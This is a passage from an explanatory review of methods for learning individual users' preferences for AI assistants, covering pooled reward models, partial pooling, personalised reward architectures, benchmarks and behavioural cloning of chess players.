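For example, stressed students might ask a study assistant for full solutions more often than relaxed students do. This wouldn't show that a particular student will want a full solution when she becomes stressed. To learn that, the assistant would need repeated observations of her, or of students known to react as she does.

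### How much group labels predict

If one model for everyone is too coarse, a designer might add each person's age, gender, education and other demographic details as inputs. How much this helps depends on how well these details predict what people think.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variation in people's ratings their characteristics explain. They used ten sets of ratings in which several people judged the same texts, for instance for toxicity or politeness. They predicted each rating from the rater's characteristics, while allowing each text its own average. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, with 1.4% for politeness and 2.9% for offensiveness. The highest figure came from a set of toxicity ratings that also recorded raters' attitudes and habits. Depending on the dataset, 25% to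 70% of the variation remained unexplained by either the text or the rater's characteristics.

In contrast, the same method explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election. Labels are useful when people's answers follow group lines, as American votes increasingly do, but most judgements of whether an email is polite don't follow them.

Hu and Collier also tried persona prompting, which means describing a person to a language model and asking it to answer as that person would. The gains were modest: for judgements of irony, where the raters' characteristics explained about 9% of the variation, adding them to the prompt gained about 1 percentage point on average. The models date from 2023, and current ones may use the descriptions better, but they can't extract information that the descriptions don't contain. Hu and Collier's regression may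 understate how much information the descriptions contain, because it ignores combinations of characteristics.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a shared language model and a small separate layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. They then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

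Layers for people's actual gender did not improve predictions significantly over having no gender layers or using random groups. On an accuracy score out of 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic equally, predictions for men scored 68.0 without gender layers, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. The models already had between 20 and 120 ratings from each person, so this experiment shows that groups add little once an agent knows someone's own judgements. Groups might still help an agent predict the judgements of a stranger.

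In a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters who were not in the training data. They trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an identification number, or both. When the models predicted how raters in the training data would judge new texts, the demographic characteristics improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Adding the characteristics to the number gave no further benefit. For raters who were not in the training data, no version did noticeably better than those that received only the text.

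Characteristics helped with familiar raters but not with new ones because the gains came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics nobody else in the data shared, such as the only Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. The model had learned to use the combination to identify the individual, and it gained little for raters whose profile many others shared.

All the raters in the follow-up lived in the United States, so the result may not hold across countries, where cultural differences are larger. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting study by Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in which including raters' characteristics improved predictions and including their identification numbers made predictions worse. Still, a designer who has room for one more input should usually prefer a person's past choices to their demographic profile.

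### How pooled comparisons hide disagreement

Standard reward models for language models use neither. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed what happens when developers fit one Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons of people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward function. For the study assistant, the hidden context is the student's type.

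A designer who could see the rewards directly might average them. The average is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ for a hint, 7 for a partial solution, and 4 for a full solution, so the designer would choose the partial solution.

Now suppose the designer sees only comparisons. Students always pick what is worth more to them, and every pair of options comes up equally often. Type A students prefer a hint to both alternatives, so the hint wins 60% of its comparisons with each. The partial solution loses to the hint 60% of the time and beats the full solution 60% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives the rewards in the last column, up to a constant:

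| | Average reward | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 6 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Partial solution | 7 | 50% | 0 |
| Full solution | 4 | 40% | −0.27 |

An assistant that maximises the fitted reward gives everyone hints. Type A students get 10 and type B students get 0. Partial solutions would give everyone 7, and giving each type its favourite would give everyone 10. The fitted model predicts the pooled data fairly well. It predicts a 57% chance of picking a hint over a partial solution, close to the true 60%, but for any individual student the chance is either 100% or 0%.

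Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With unlimited data, and a reward function free to give each option any score, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count. This is an old voting rule that, in this setting, scores each option by how often it wins against the others on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research that treats alignment as a voting problem, give a short proof. At the best fit, every option $y$ satisfies

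$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over the options that $y$ might face. The left side is the rate at which the model predicts that $y$ wins, and the right side is the rate at which it really wins. If the two differed, changing $r(y)$ slightly would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with $r(y)$, so an option with a higher real winning rate must have a higher fitted reward.

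One awkward property of Borda count is that the winner can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the comparisons also include no help, which is worth 1 to every student. The hint still wins 60% of its comparisons. But everyone prefers a partial solution to no help, so the partial solution's average rises from 50% to 67% and it becomes the winner, even though no student's opinion of hints or partial solutions has changed.

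Halpern and colleagues point out a related problem with language models, which often give the same answer in many slightly different wordings. An answer's score then depends heavily on how it compares with whichever answer came up most often.

People can also gain by misreporting what they want. In the original example with three options, suppose type B students claim to like partial solutions best and full solutions second. The partial solution then wins 70% of its comparisons and beats the hint, so these students get 7 instead of 0.

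#### Noise and strength of preference

The outcome also depends on how reliably people choose. If students follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 0.1$, they often pick the option that is worth less to them. The partial solution then wins 55% of its comparisons and the hint 51%, so the fitted model agrees with the average reward. At $\beta = 1$, the hint wins again. People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so their mistake rate reflects how much they care. This is why noise can help.

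Choices without noise carry no such information. If type A students valued a hint at 7.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, although the average value of a hint would fall from 6 to about 4.3. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons of this kind. They also show that the standard method does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. The study assistant doesn't meet this condition, because a student's type raises the value of a hint and lowers the value of a full solution.

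The consequences are worse when a minority cares more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the chatbot learns from pooled comparisons, it will stop mentioning the grant, seriously harming the few students who need it. But underweighting strong preferences can also be useful, because it prevents a small group with extreme views from deciding the outcome.

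Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks options by how many of these pairwise votes they win. In the study assistant's data, a 60% majority for hints would then look the same as unanimity.

#### Disagreement in a real dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on this data and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data.

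Their remedy is a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagreed or judged by different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of the range, the failure rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The disagreement in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. The study assistant also could not use a range of scores to identify which type of student it is helping, although its designer could use the range to see that there is more than one type.

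### The argument for personalised preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should stop training for an "average user" who may not exist. The paper treats disagreement between annotators as information about what people want, not as noise. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a model trained on the pooled data will be direct with everyone. Someone whose preferences on tone, length and level of detail are all in the minority will get responses that don't match any of them.

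Part of the argument rests on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy the following four conditions for every possible set of rankings. The group ranking must not contain a cycle, in which the group prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result. The group's ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third. Borda count violates the last condition, as the option of no help showed.

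Gârbacea admits that the theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns rankings and reward models use numerical scores and probabilities. The paper uses it as a "conceptual motivation" for the weaker claim that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. That claim is sound. Averaging rewards, for example, avoids the theorem because it uses more information than rankings contain, but it assumes that 10 points for one student are worth as much as 10 points for another, which no set of choices can establish.

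Personalisation does not remove the problem either. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and technical level adapt to the user, while factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall between these two groups and need extra safeguards. Somebody still has to set these boundaries and the common rules on behalf of people who disagree. Gârbacea suggests doing this through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do.

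The paper also describes personalisation as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This holds for the study assistant only if it can identify a student's type. Suppose it guesses the type correctly with probability $q$ and gives the student what the guessed type likes best. A correct guess is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, so the expected value is $10q$. Giving everyone a partial solution is worth 7, so personalisation has a higher expected value only if the assistant is right more than 70% of the time. If it knows only that most students are type A, it will be right just 60% of the time.

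### The case for pooling

Pooling gives a model far more data. Annotators in the toxicity study supplied about 22 ratings each on average, compared with more than 100,000 for the whole group. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the population average is very precise, while an estimate from one person's 22 ratings can be quite inaccurate. An agent can also use the population model for someone it has no data on.

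A single model also makes shared standards easier to enforce, because a regulator or outside researcher can test one system and learn how it treats everybody. If every user has a different version, each may fail differently. Gârbacea replies that the common rules of bounded personalisation would preserve accountability, and that existing systems already behave inconsistently across users. Both points are reasonable, but an auditor would still have to check that personal settings never override the common rules.

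Cost is a weaker objection to giving each user a separate model than it used to be. Gârbacea cites a system that uses a single graphics processor to serve thousands of small add-on models, each of which could belong to a different user.

### Partial pooling

A designer doesn't have to choose between the population's data and the individual's. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, combines them. If $\bar{y}_u$ is the average of $n_u$ observations of person $u$, and $\mu$ is the population average, the estimate for that person is

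$$\hat{\theta}_u = \lambda_u \bar{y}_u + (1-\lambda_u)\mu, \qquad \lambda_u = \frac{n_u}{n_u + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

$\sigma^2$ is the variance of one person's observations around that person's true value, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true values across people. With no observations, $\lambda_u$ is 0 and the estimate is the population average. As observations accumulate, $\lambda_u$ approaches 1 and the estimate comes to depend almost entirely on the person's own data. Those data also get more weight when they are less noisy or when people differ more from one another.

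Suppose a student rates each hint she receives, and $\sigma^2$ equals $\tau^2$, so $\lambda_u = n_u/(n_u+1)$. The population average for hints is 6. If she rates one hint at 9, the estimate for her is 7.5. If she rates three hints and her average is 9, the estimate is 8.25, and after nine hints with the same average it is 8.7.

The expected squared error is $\tau^2$ for the population average and $\sigma^2/n_u$ for the person's own average. The population average is therefore better until $n_u$ exceeds $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, after which the person's own average is better. Partial pooling, which combines the two averages, has a smaller expected error than either if the designer has good estimates of the two variances.

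Multilevel models apply the same idea to several layers at once, such as people within neighbourhoods. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* recommends that medical researchers use them to study neighbourhood effects without committing the ecological fallacy. An AI system could start from the average for a person's country or age group instead of $\mu$. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) suggest that group information may be useful as such a base rate. The benefit will be small where groups differ as little as they did in most of Hu and Collier's datasets.

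Partial pooling minimises average error across people, but it distorts the estimates for unusual people most, because it pulls them furthest towards the group mean while data are scarce. Fisher and colleagues also object that multilevel models describe each person as a deviation from the group rather than studying how that person changes over time.

The study assistant may also fail to learn which type a new student is. Its starting estimates for her are 6 for a hint, 7 for a partial solution and 4 for a full solution, so it gives her a partial solution. Both types value that at 7, so the assistant can't tell her type from her rating. If it always chooses the option with the highest estimate, it will probably keep giving her partial solutions, and she will get 7 each time when she could have had 10. To find out more, it has to try another option or ask her a question.

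## Inferring one person's preferences from little data

To find out which of the two types a student is, the study assistant needs evidence that distinguishes them, such as whether the student chooses a hint or a full solution.

### Updating the probability of a type

Suppose the assistant offers a new student a hint or a full solution, and students pick the option their type prefers 80% of the time. Before she chooses, the probability that she is type B is 0.4. If she picks the full solution, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

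$$P(B \mid \text{full}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.32}{0.44} \approx 0.73$$

The numerator is the chance that a student is type B and picks the full solution. The denominator adds the chance that a student is type A and picks it anyway. If she makes the same choice on the next problem, the same calculation with 0.73 in place of 0.4 gives 0.91.

Acting on a guess about the student's type is better than giving a partial solution only if the guess is more than 70% likely to be right. The full solution is therefore best when the probability of type B is above 70%, the hint when it is below 30%, and the partial solution in between. One choice by the student is enough to change what the assistant does, because the probability rises to 73% if she picks the full solution and falls to 14% if she picks the hint.

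The assistant can also calculate how much a question would help. Without asking anything, it gives partial solutions and the student gets 7 per problem. After one question it gives her whatever she picked, which suits her 80% of the time, so the expected value is 8. After two questions the expected value is 8.64, and after three it is 8.96. Each question adds less than the one before, so an assistant that also counts the student's time should soon stop asking. Choosing questions by how much the answers will improve later decisions is called active preference elicitation. Asking the student to choose between a partial solution and no help would reveal nothing about her type, because both types prefer the partial solution.

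These numbers depend on the assumed 80%. If one problem in four comes up just before a deadline, when type A students also want full solutions, type A students pick the full solution 35% of the time overall, not 20%. One choice of the full solution then raises the probability of type B only to 0.60, so the assistant should keep giving partial solutions. Two choices on the same evening are weaker evidence than two choices a week apart, because one deadline could explain both.

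### Mixtures of user types

The study assistant starts with a table of what each type wants. A real developer has to learn the types from data. In a mixture model, there are $K$ types, each with its own reward function $r_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the population. The probability of all the choices that person $u$ made is

$$P(\text{choices of } u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_i \sigma\big(r_k(\text{chosen}_i) - r_k(\text{rejected}_i)\big)$$

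where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can fit the model by alternating two steps: use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each type is for each person, then refit each reward function, giving most weight to the people who probably belong to it. The training data must record who made each choice. A new user supplies a few choices, and Bayes' rule does the rest. The model works badly for someone who resembles none of the $K$ types.

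A related design, the mixture of experts, lets the weights depend on the prompt instead of the person:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

Training the model requires no record of which person made each choice. To personalise it, the developer keeps the component functions and adjusts their weights to fit one person's choices. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that ordinary training produces components that behave almost identically, so changing their weights has little effect. They added penalties that push the model to use few components per prompt and make the components disagree. They then tested it on distinct preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Fifty examples raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, to 72.1%, while the same model without the penalties gained 9.6 points. With only five examples, the model with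 the penalties gained 14 points.

Those preferences were unusually clear-cut. On PersonalLLM, a test whose simulated users each combine several tastes, the improved model gained only 2.5 points, and the ordinary version lost accuracy.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the category with a list of numbers, $z$, that the reward function takes as an extra input. With so many possible values of $z$, applying Bayes' rule exactly takes too much computation. They therefore trained a second neural network, the encoder, to read a person's choices and output an approximate probability distribution $q(z \mid \text{choices})$. Training maximises

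$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is larger when the model better predicts $y$, the person's choice between options $s_A$ and $s_B$. The second term measures how far the encoder's output is from a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, and it discourages strong conclusions from little evidence.

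The training data are comparisons grouped by annotator. A new user answers a few comparisons, and the encoder produces a distribution over $z$ from those answers without further training. A wide distribution means the user's preferences are still uncertain, so the developer can pick the next question to narrow it. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods on language tasks.

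Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The learned rewards might span 1 point for one user and 100 for another, which disrupts the training of a policy meant to serve both. Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by putting the rewards on a bounded scale.

A more serious failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives everyone nearly the same distribution, so the model describes the population rather than individuals. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, saw this happen in simulated robot tasks with many variables and long sequences of actions. The encoder also accepts only a fixed number of comparisons, so they had to train a new model whenever they changed the number of questions for users.

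### Ideal points

Another approach comes from psychology, where Coombs proposed that each person has an ideal and prefers whatever is closest to it. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, applied this to language and image models. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ are the positions of two options and $\mathbf{a}$ is the person's ideal point, then

$$P(i \succ j) = h\big(\|\mathbf{x}_j - \mathbf{a}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{a}\|^2\big)$$

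where $h$ is any increasing function that equals one half at zero. For example, place the three kinds of help on a line according to how much of the answer they give away, with the hint at 0, the partial solution at 0.5 and the full solution at 1. A student whose ideal is 0.3 likes partial solutions best, then hints, then full solutions.

With only a few answers from each person, a developer can't locate everyone's ideal separately. Chen and colleagues therefore place each person's ideal at a weighted average of $K$ prototype points:

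$$\mathbf{a}_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \mathbf{p}_k, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1$$

The developer uses every user's comparisons to fit the prototypes and the positions of the options. For a new user, the developer fits only that person's weights, using some comparisons the person has answered. Before the first answer, the average of the known users' weights can serve as a guess.

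A weighted average of prototypes always lies between them, so the model cannot represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than any prototype's. If the prototypes on the line of help are at 0.3 and 0.9, no set of weights can put a student's ideal at 0. The model will keep predicting that she prefers partial solutions to hints, even if she always picks hints.

### Rewards as weighted sums

Expanding the squares in the ideal-point formula shows that the person affects the choice only through the product $\mathbf{a} \cdot (\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j)$. An ideal point therefore acts much like a list of weights on the features of the options. Low-rank reward models use such weights directly. They represent a person's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that everyone shares, as in the model of Lee and colleagues. Two such methods are *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025)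 and PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the fitting procedure for LoRe. The training data are comparisons labelled with the person who made them. The developer searches for the shared functions $\mathbf{V}$ and everyone's weights $\mathbf{w}_u$ at the same time, to minimise

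$$\sum_{(i,\,j,\,u)} -\log \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_u^{\top} (\mathbf{V}(i) - \mathbf{V}(j))\big)$$

where person $u$ preferred $i$ to $j$. For a new user, the developer keeps $\mathbf{V}$ fixed and finds only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the differences in the shared scores as its inputs. With five shared functions there are five numbers to estimate, and Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough.

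Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with one shared model for all users and with a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers per user, PReF separated preferred from rejected responses 10% to 15% better than the shared model. Separate models did poorly, because each had to learn everything from one person's answers.

LoRe requires weights of zero or more, so it can't represent someone who dislikes a quality that others like. Freedman removes this restriction. Freedman also proposes refitting the weights as a society's values change, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the whole model. But refitting can't account for a consideration that none of the shared functions scores.

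### How varied the training users must be

If every student in the training data puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the two rows of the study assistant's table, they all value a hint, a partial solution and a full solution at 5, 7 and 5. A developer could then explain their choices perfectly with two shared functions that both give these values. This does these students no harm, but when a pure type A student arrives, no non-negative weights on those functions will rank the hint first.

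If half the students instead have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half have the reverse, the first group values the help at 8, 7 and 2, and the second at 2, 7 and 8. If the developer uses those two lists as the shared functions, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 on them give exactly 10, 7 and 0, the values of a type A student.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a general condition on user diversity. Let $\boldsymbol{\lambda}_u$ be the true weights of user $u$, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the error in a candidate model's shared functions. The average squared effect of this error on users' rewards is

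$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\boldsymbol{\lambda}_u^{\top} \mathbf{g})^2\big]$$

The condition requires this quantity to stay above some positive minimum for every candidate model that has nearly the right weights but would give some users a worse response than they could have had. Users' choices can then expose the error. A simple way to meet the condition is to have users whose weights vary in every dimension of the shared functions.

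Kang proves that if the user diversity condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current best estimate has bounded total regret, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the total regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang therefore describes user diversity as both sufficient and necessary for efficient learning.

The necessity result is weaker than this suggests. The proofs also assume a closed and bounded set of candidate models and a minimum gap between each user's best response and the next best. Under those assumptions, the condition seems impossible to violate, because a model with nearly the right weights, whose errors barely affect anyone's rewards, will recommend the right responses and cause no regret. Kang's simulations include only a case in which the condition holds. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users,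 but low diversity most harms people like the type A student in the example, who came later.

### Training on anonymous choices

Mixtures of user types, variational models, ideal-point models and low-rank models all require records of which choices came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues developed a method, P3L, that can work without them. A neural network turns each recording of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison, they subtract the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen behaviour's list. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. If some people want a robot arm to reach left and others want it to reach right, their disagreement should appear as one of these directions.

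Each direction $\mathbf{w}_i$, in both its orientations, serves as a candidate reward function. A new user answers some comparisons, and the weight on each candidate is

$$k_i = \frac{\exp\big(\text{average of } \log \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i^{\top} \mathbf{d})\big)}{\sum_{m} \exp\big(\text{average of } \log \sigma(\mathbf{w}_m^{\top} \mathbf{d})\big)}$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected behaviour. This resembles Bayes' rule, but with an average where Bayes' rule has a sum. Applied to a student who always picks full solutions, it would give type B a weight of 0.8 after one choice and still 0.8 after a hundred. More answers make the weights less noisy, but they never make the model more certain.

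Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users who each cared about one goal. In a task where a robot arm could reach for any of four targets, P3L predicted 93.5% of users' choices without knowing which user had made each training choice. Variational preference learning, which had this information, predicted 52%, close to chance. When the test user wanted a target that no training user had wanted, P3L predicted 94% of choices and variational preference learning predicted 42%.

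Predicting choices was easier than acting on them. In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, the anonymous version of P3L predicted 72% of choices correctly, but policies trained on its rewards completed the user's preferred task only 5% of the time. When P3L was also given the identity of the person who made each choice, policies completed the preferred task 66% of the time.

Anonymous training protects the annotators, but a personal model still stores information about its user. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model may encode political beliefs, health or income, even if the user never mentioned them. Someone with access to the model could use it for surveillance or persuasion aimed at the user's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues say that models with readable components may make such misuse easier. *EpiPersona* suggests keeping the personal part of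 the model on the user's device, or adding random noise to it so that nobody can recover exact details.

### Choosing whom to ask

Collecting choices from people is expensive, so developers sometimes have a language model guess what each person would choose. These guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed a method for deciding which guesses to replace with real answers. Up to a constant, the value of asking person $u$ a question is approximately

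$$s \times w_u \times (U_u + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here $s$ is the expected squared error of the guess, which the researchers estimate by querying three other language models. The weight $w_u$ is larger for people whom the developer wants to prioritise. $U_u$ measures how accurate the data about person $u$ already are, with 1 meaning perfect. At $\rho = 1$, this accuracy does not affect how much a question counts. At $\rho = -5$, a question to someone with $U_u = 0.77$ counts about 1.8 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with $U_u = 0.90$.

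Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic personas, using answers already in the dataset in place of human ones. They measured the gap in accuracy between models trained only on guesses and models trained only on true answers. With true answers to 20% of the questions, the method closed 75% to 86% of this gap. Choosing the questions on which the language model was least certain closed 40% to 49% of it.

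Which personas got priority had a large effect on the data but little effect on the trained models. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas gave them more than a third of the questions and made their data 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate. Across four priority settings, each measure of the models' accuracy on personas in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points. The choice of method mattered more, improving accuracy by at least 0.37 points over asking at random.

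### Lasting preferences and momentary choices

A few choices may reflect the situation more than the person's lasting traits. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues designed EpiPersona to separate the two. A language model converts each past choice into a list of numbers that represents the trait behind it. The system then replaces this list with the nearest entry in a shared catalogue of traits, which it learns from everyone's data. Someone who wants brief answers at work and someone who wants them while shopping can get the same entry. To predict a new choice, the system combines the person's entries with the current conversation.

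Accuracy was lower on conversations that didn't resemble a person's earlier ones than on those that did, by 0.04 for EpiPersona and by 0.14 and 0.18 for two methods that summarise a person's history in words. This is evidence that the catalogue helps when the subject changes. Showing that the traits last would require data from the same people months apart.

### Accuracy on new users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. The reward models usually had to choose between the two without any information about the user.

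The best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Its accuracy rose to 98% to 99% when it was given the user's criteria, so the task is easy once a model knows what the user wants. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores without the criteria to overlap between personal and general preferences. Another likely reason is that the unsuitable answers were also lower in general quality. Human raters scored them 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, out of 5, on qualities such as relevance and helpfulness.

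The table below compares several methods on new users, where chance is 50%. The PersonalLLM column shows results for simulated users in its most diverse setting. The test choices in the PRISM column come from real people. The models in the last two columns are built on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

| Method | PersonalLLM, tested by Lee and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues | PRISM, tested by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues |
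|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry model for everyone | 90.5% | 58–61% | 57.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 58–67% | 58.2% |
| Ideal points (PAL) | 89.3% | 49–51% | not tested |
| Low-rank rewards (LoRe) | 88.6% | not tested | 51.7% |
| Low-rank rewards (PReF) | 81.1% | not tested | not tested |

On PersonalLLM, the shared model beat all four personalised methods. Lee and colleagues' own method, a low-rank model that also estimates its uncertainty about each user, scored higher than the shared model, at 95.1%. Tests on users from the training data can mislead. PReF scored 94.4% on those users but more than 13 points lower on new ones.

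The RewardBench column is a hard test for methods that learn from a person's earlier choices, because the benchmark has only one question per user. Ma and colleagues had to adapt variational preference learning and PAL to work without those choices. The ranking depends on the underlying language model. With a smaller Llama, the shared model scored 69% to 71% and variational preference learning scored 54% to 57%.

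On PRISM, variational preference learning is about 1 point ahead of the shared model, which is within the margin of error. EpiPersona scored 58.5% in the same comparison. Scores are much lower than on PersonalLLM, perhaps partly because real people are less consistent than simulated ones.

### Putting a person's history in the prompt

A much simpler way to personalise, which needs no special training, is to give a language model the user's past conversations or choices and have it infer what they want. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested this on PRISM with two language models as judges. Without any information about the person, the judges predicted about 56% of choices correctly. Adding a written summary of the person's history raised this to 57–58%, while adding a few examples of past choices made little difference or lowered accuracy. The version of EpiPersona that describes preferences in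 words reached 59%. On a second dataset, from the website Chatbot Arena, most of the summaries lowered accuracy.

Ma and colleagues also found that adding a user's raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. A history shows what someone asked about, but the model still has to infer what they would want from the next answer. They trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of the user's likely criteria. Replacing the raw history with this list restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above its original level.

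The judges in these experiments are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a history. Users can also easily inspect and correct a prompt, whereas a list of weights means little to them. However, a raw history exposes far more about a person than a handful of weights, because it contains their own words, including things they said for unrelated reasons.

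## Predicting what a particular person will do

An agent sometimes needs to predict what a person will do, even when that differs from what the person wants. A chess tutor, for example, should know which mistakes its pupil is likely to make. No pupil wants to blunder, so a reward function for winning predicts those mistakes poorly.

### Behavioural cloning

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. The designer collects records of the states people were in and the actions they took, then trains a model to predict the action from the state. Training minimises the loss

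$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the action $a_i$ that the person really took in state $s_i$. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts as well as one that always narrows the choice to four equally likely actions, one of them correct.

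The loss scores each step separately, always starting from a state that the person reached. A clone acting on its own has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Suppose a clone of a student works through a 20-step calculation, with a 1% chance at each step of writing something the student never would. If it recovered at once, it would get 0.2 steps wrong on average. But after a mistake, the clone faces a page unlike any in its training data. If it never recovers, the average rises to 2.0 wrong steps, or 7.2 for a 40-step calculation. As long as mistakes are rare, the number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the length.

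Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make the problem worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some such tasks the error grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if the error on the training data is small. Longer demonstrations don't help. A clone can therefore predict someone's next action well but simulate an hour of their behaviour badly.

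### Chess players by skill level

Chess is a good place to test individual prediction because the website Lichess stores billions of moves, each tied to an account with a skill rating. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice matches the player's move.

Strong chess programs are poor at predicting human moves because they look for the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained on human games, one for each band of ratings. Maia picks the move a player is most likely to make without searching ahead, because searching tended to make its predictions worse. At best, it predicted just over 52% of moves correctly. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the player's rating as an input.

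*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which reached 57.1% accuracy in predicting players' moves on a set of positions where Maia-2 scored 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Maia-3 uses a new network design and takes in both players' ratings and the seven previous positions. The earlier positions made people's moves substantially easier to predict. People follow plans, whereas a perfect player would need to know how a position arose only to apply a few rules about castling and repetition.

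All three are population-level models, adjusted only for skill. Two players with the same rating get the same prediction in the same game.

### Models of one player

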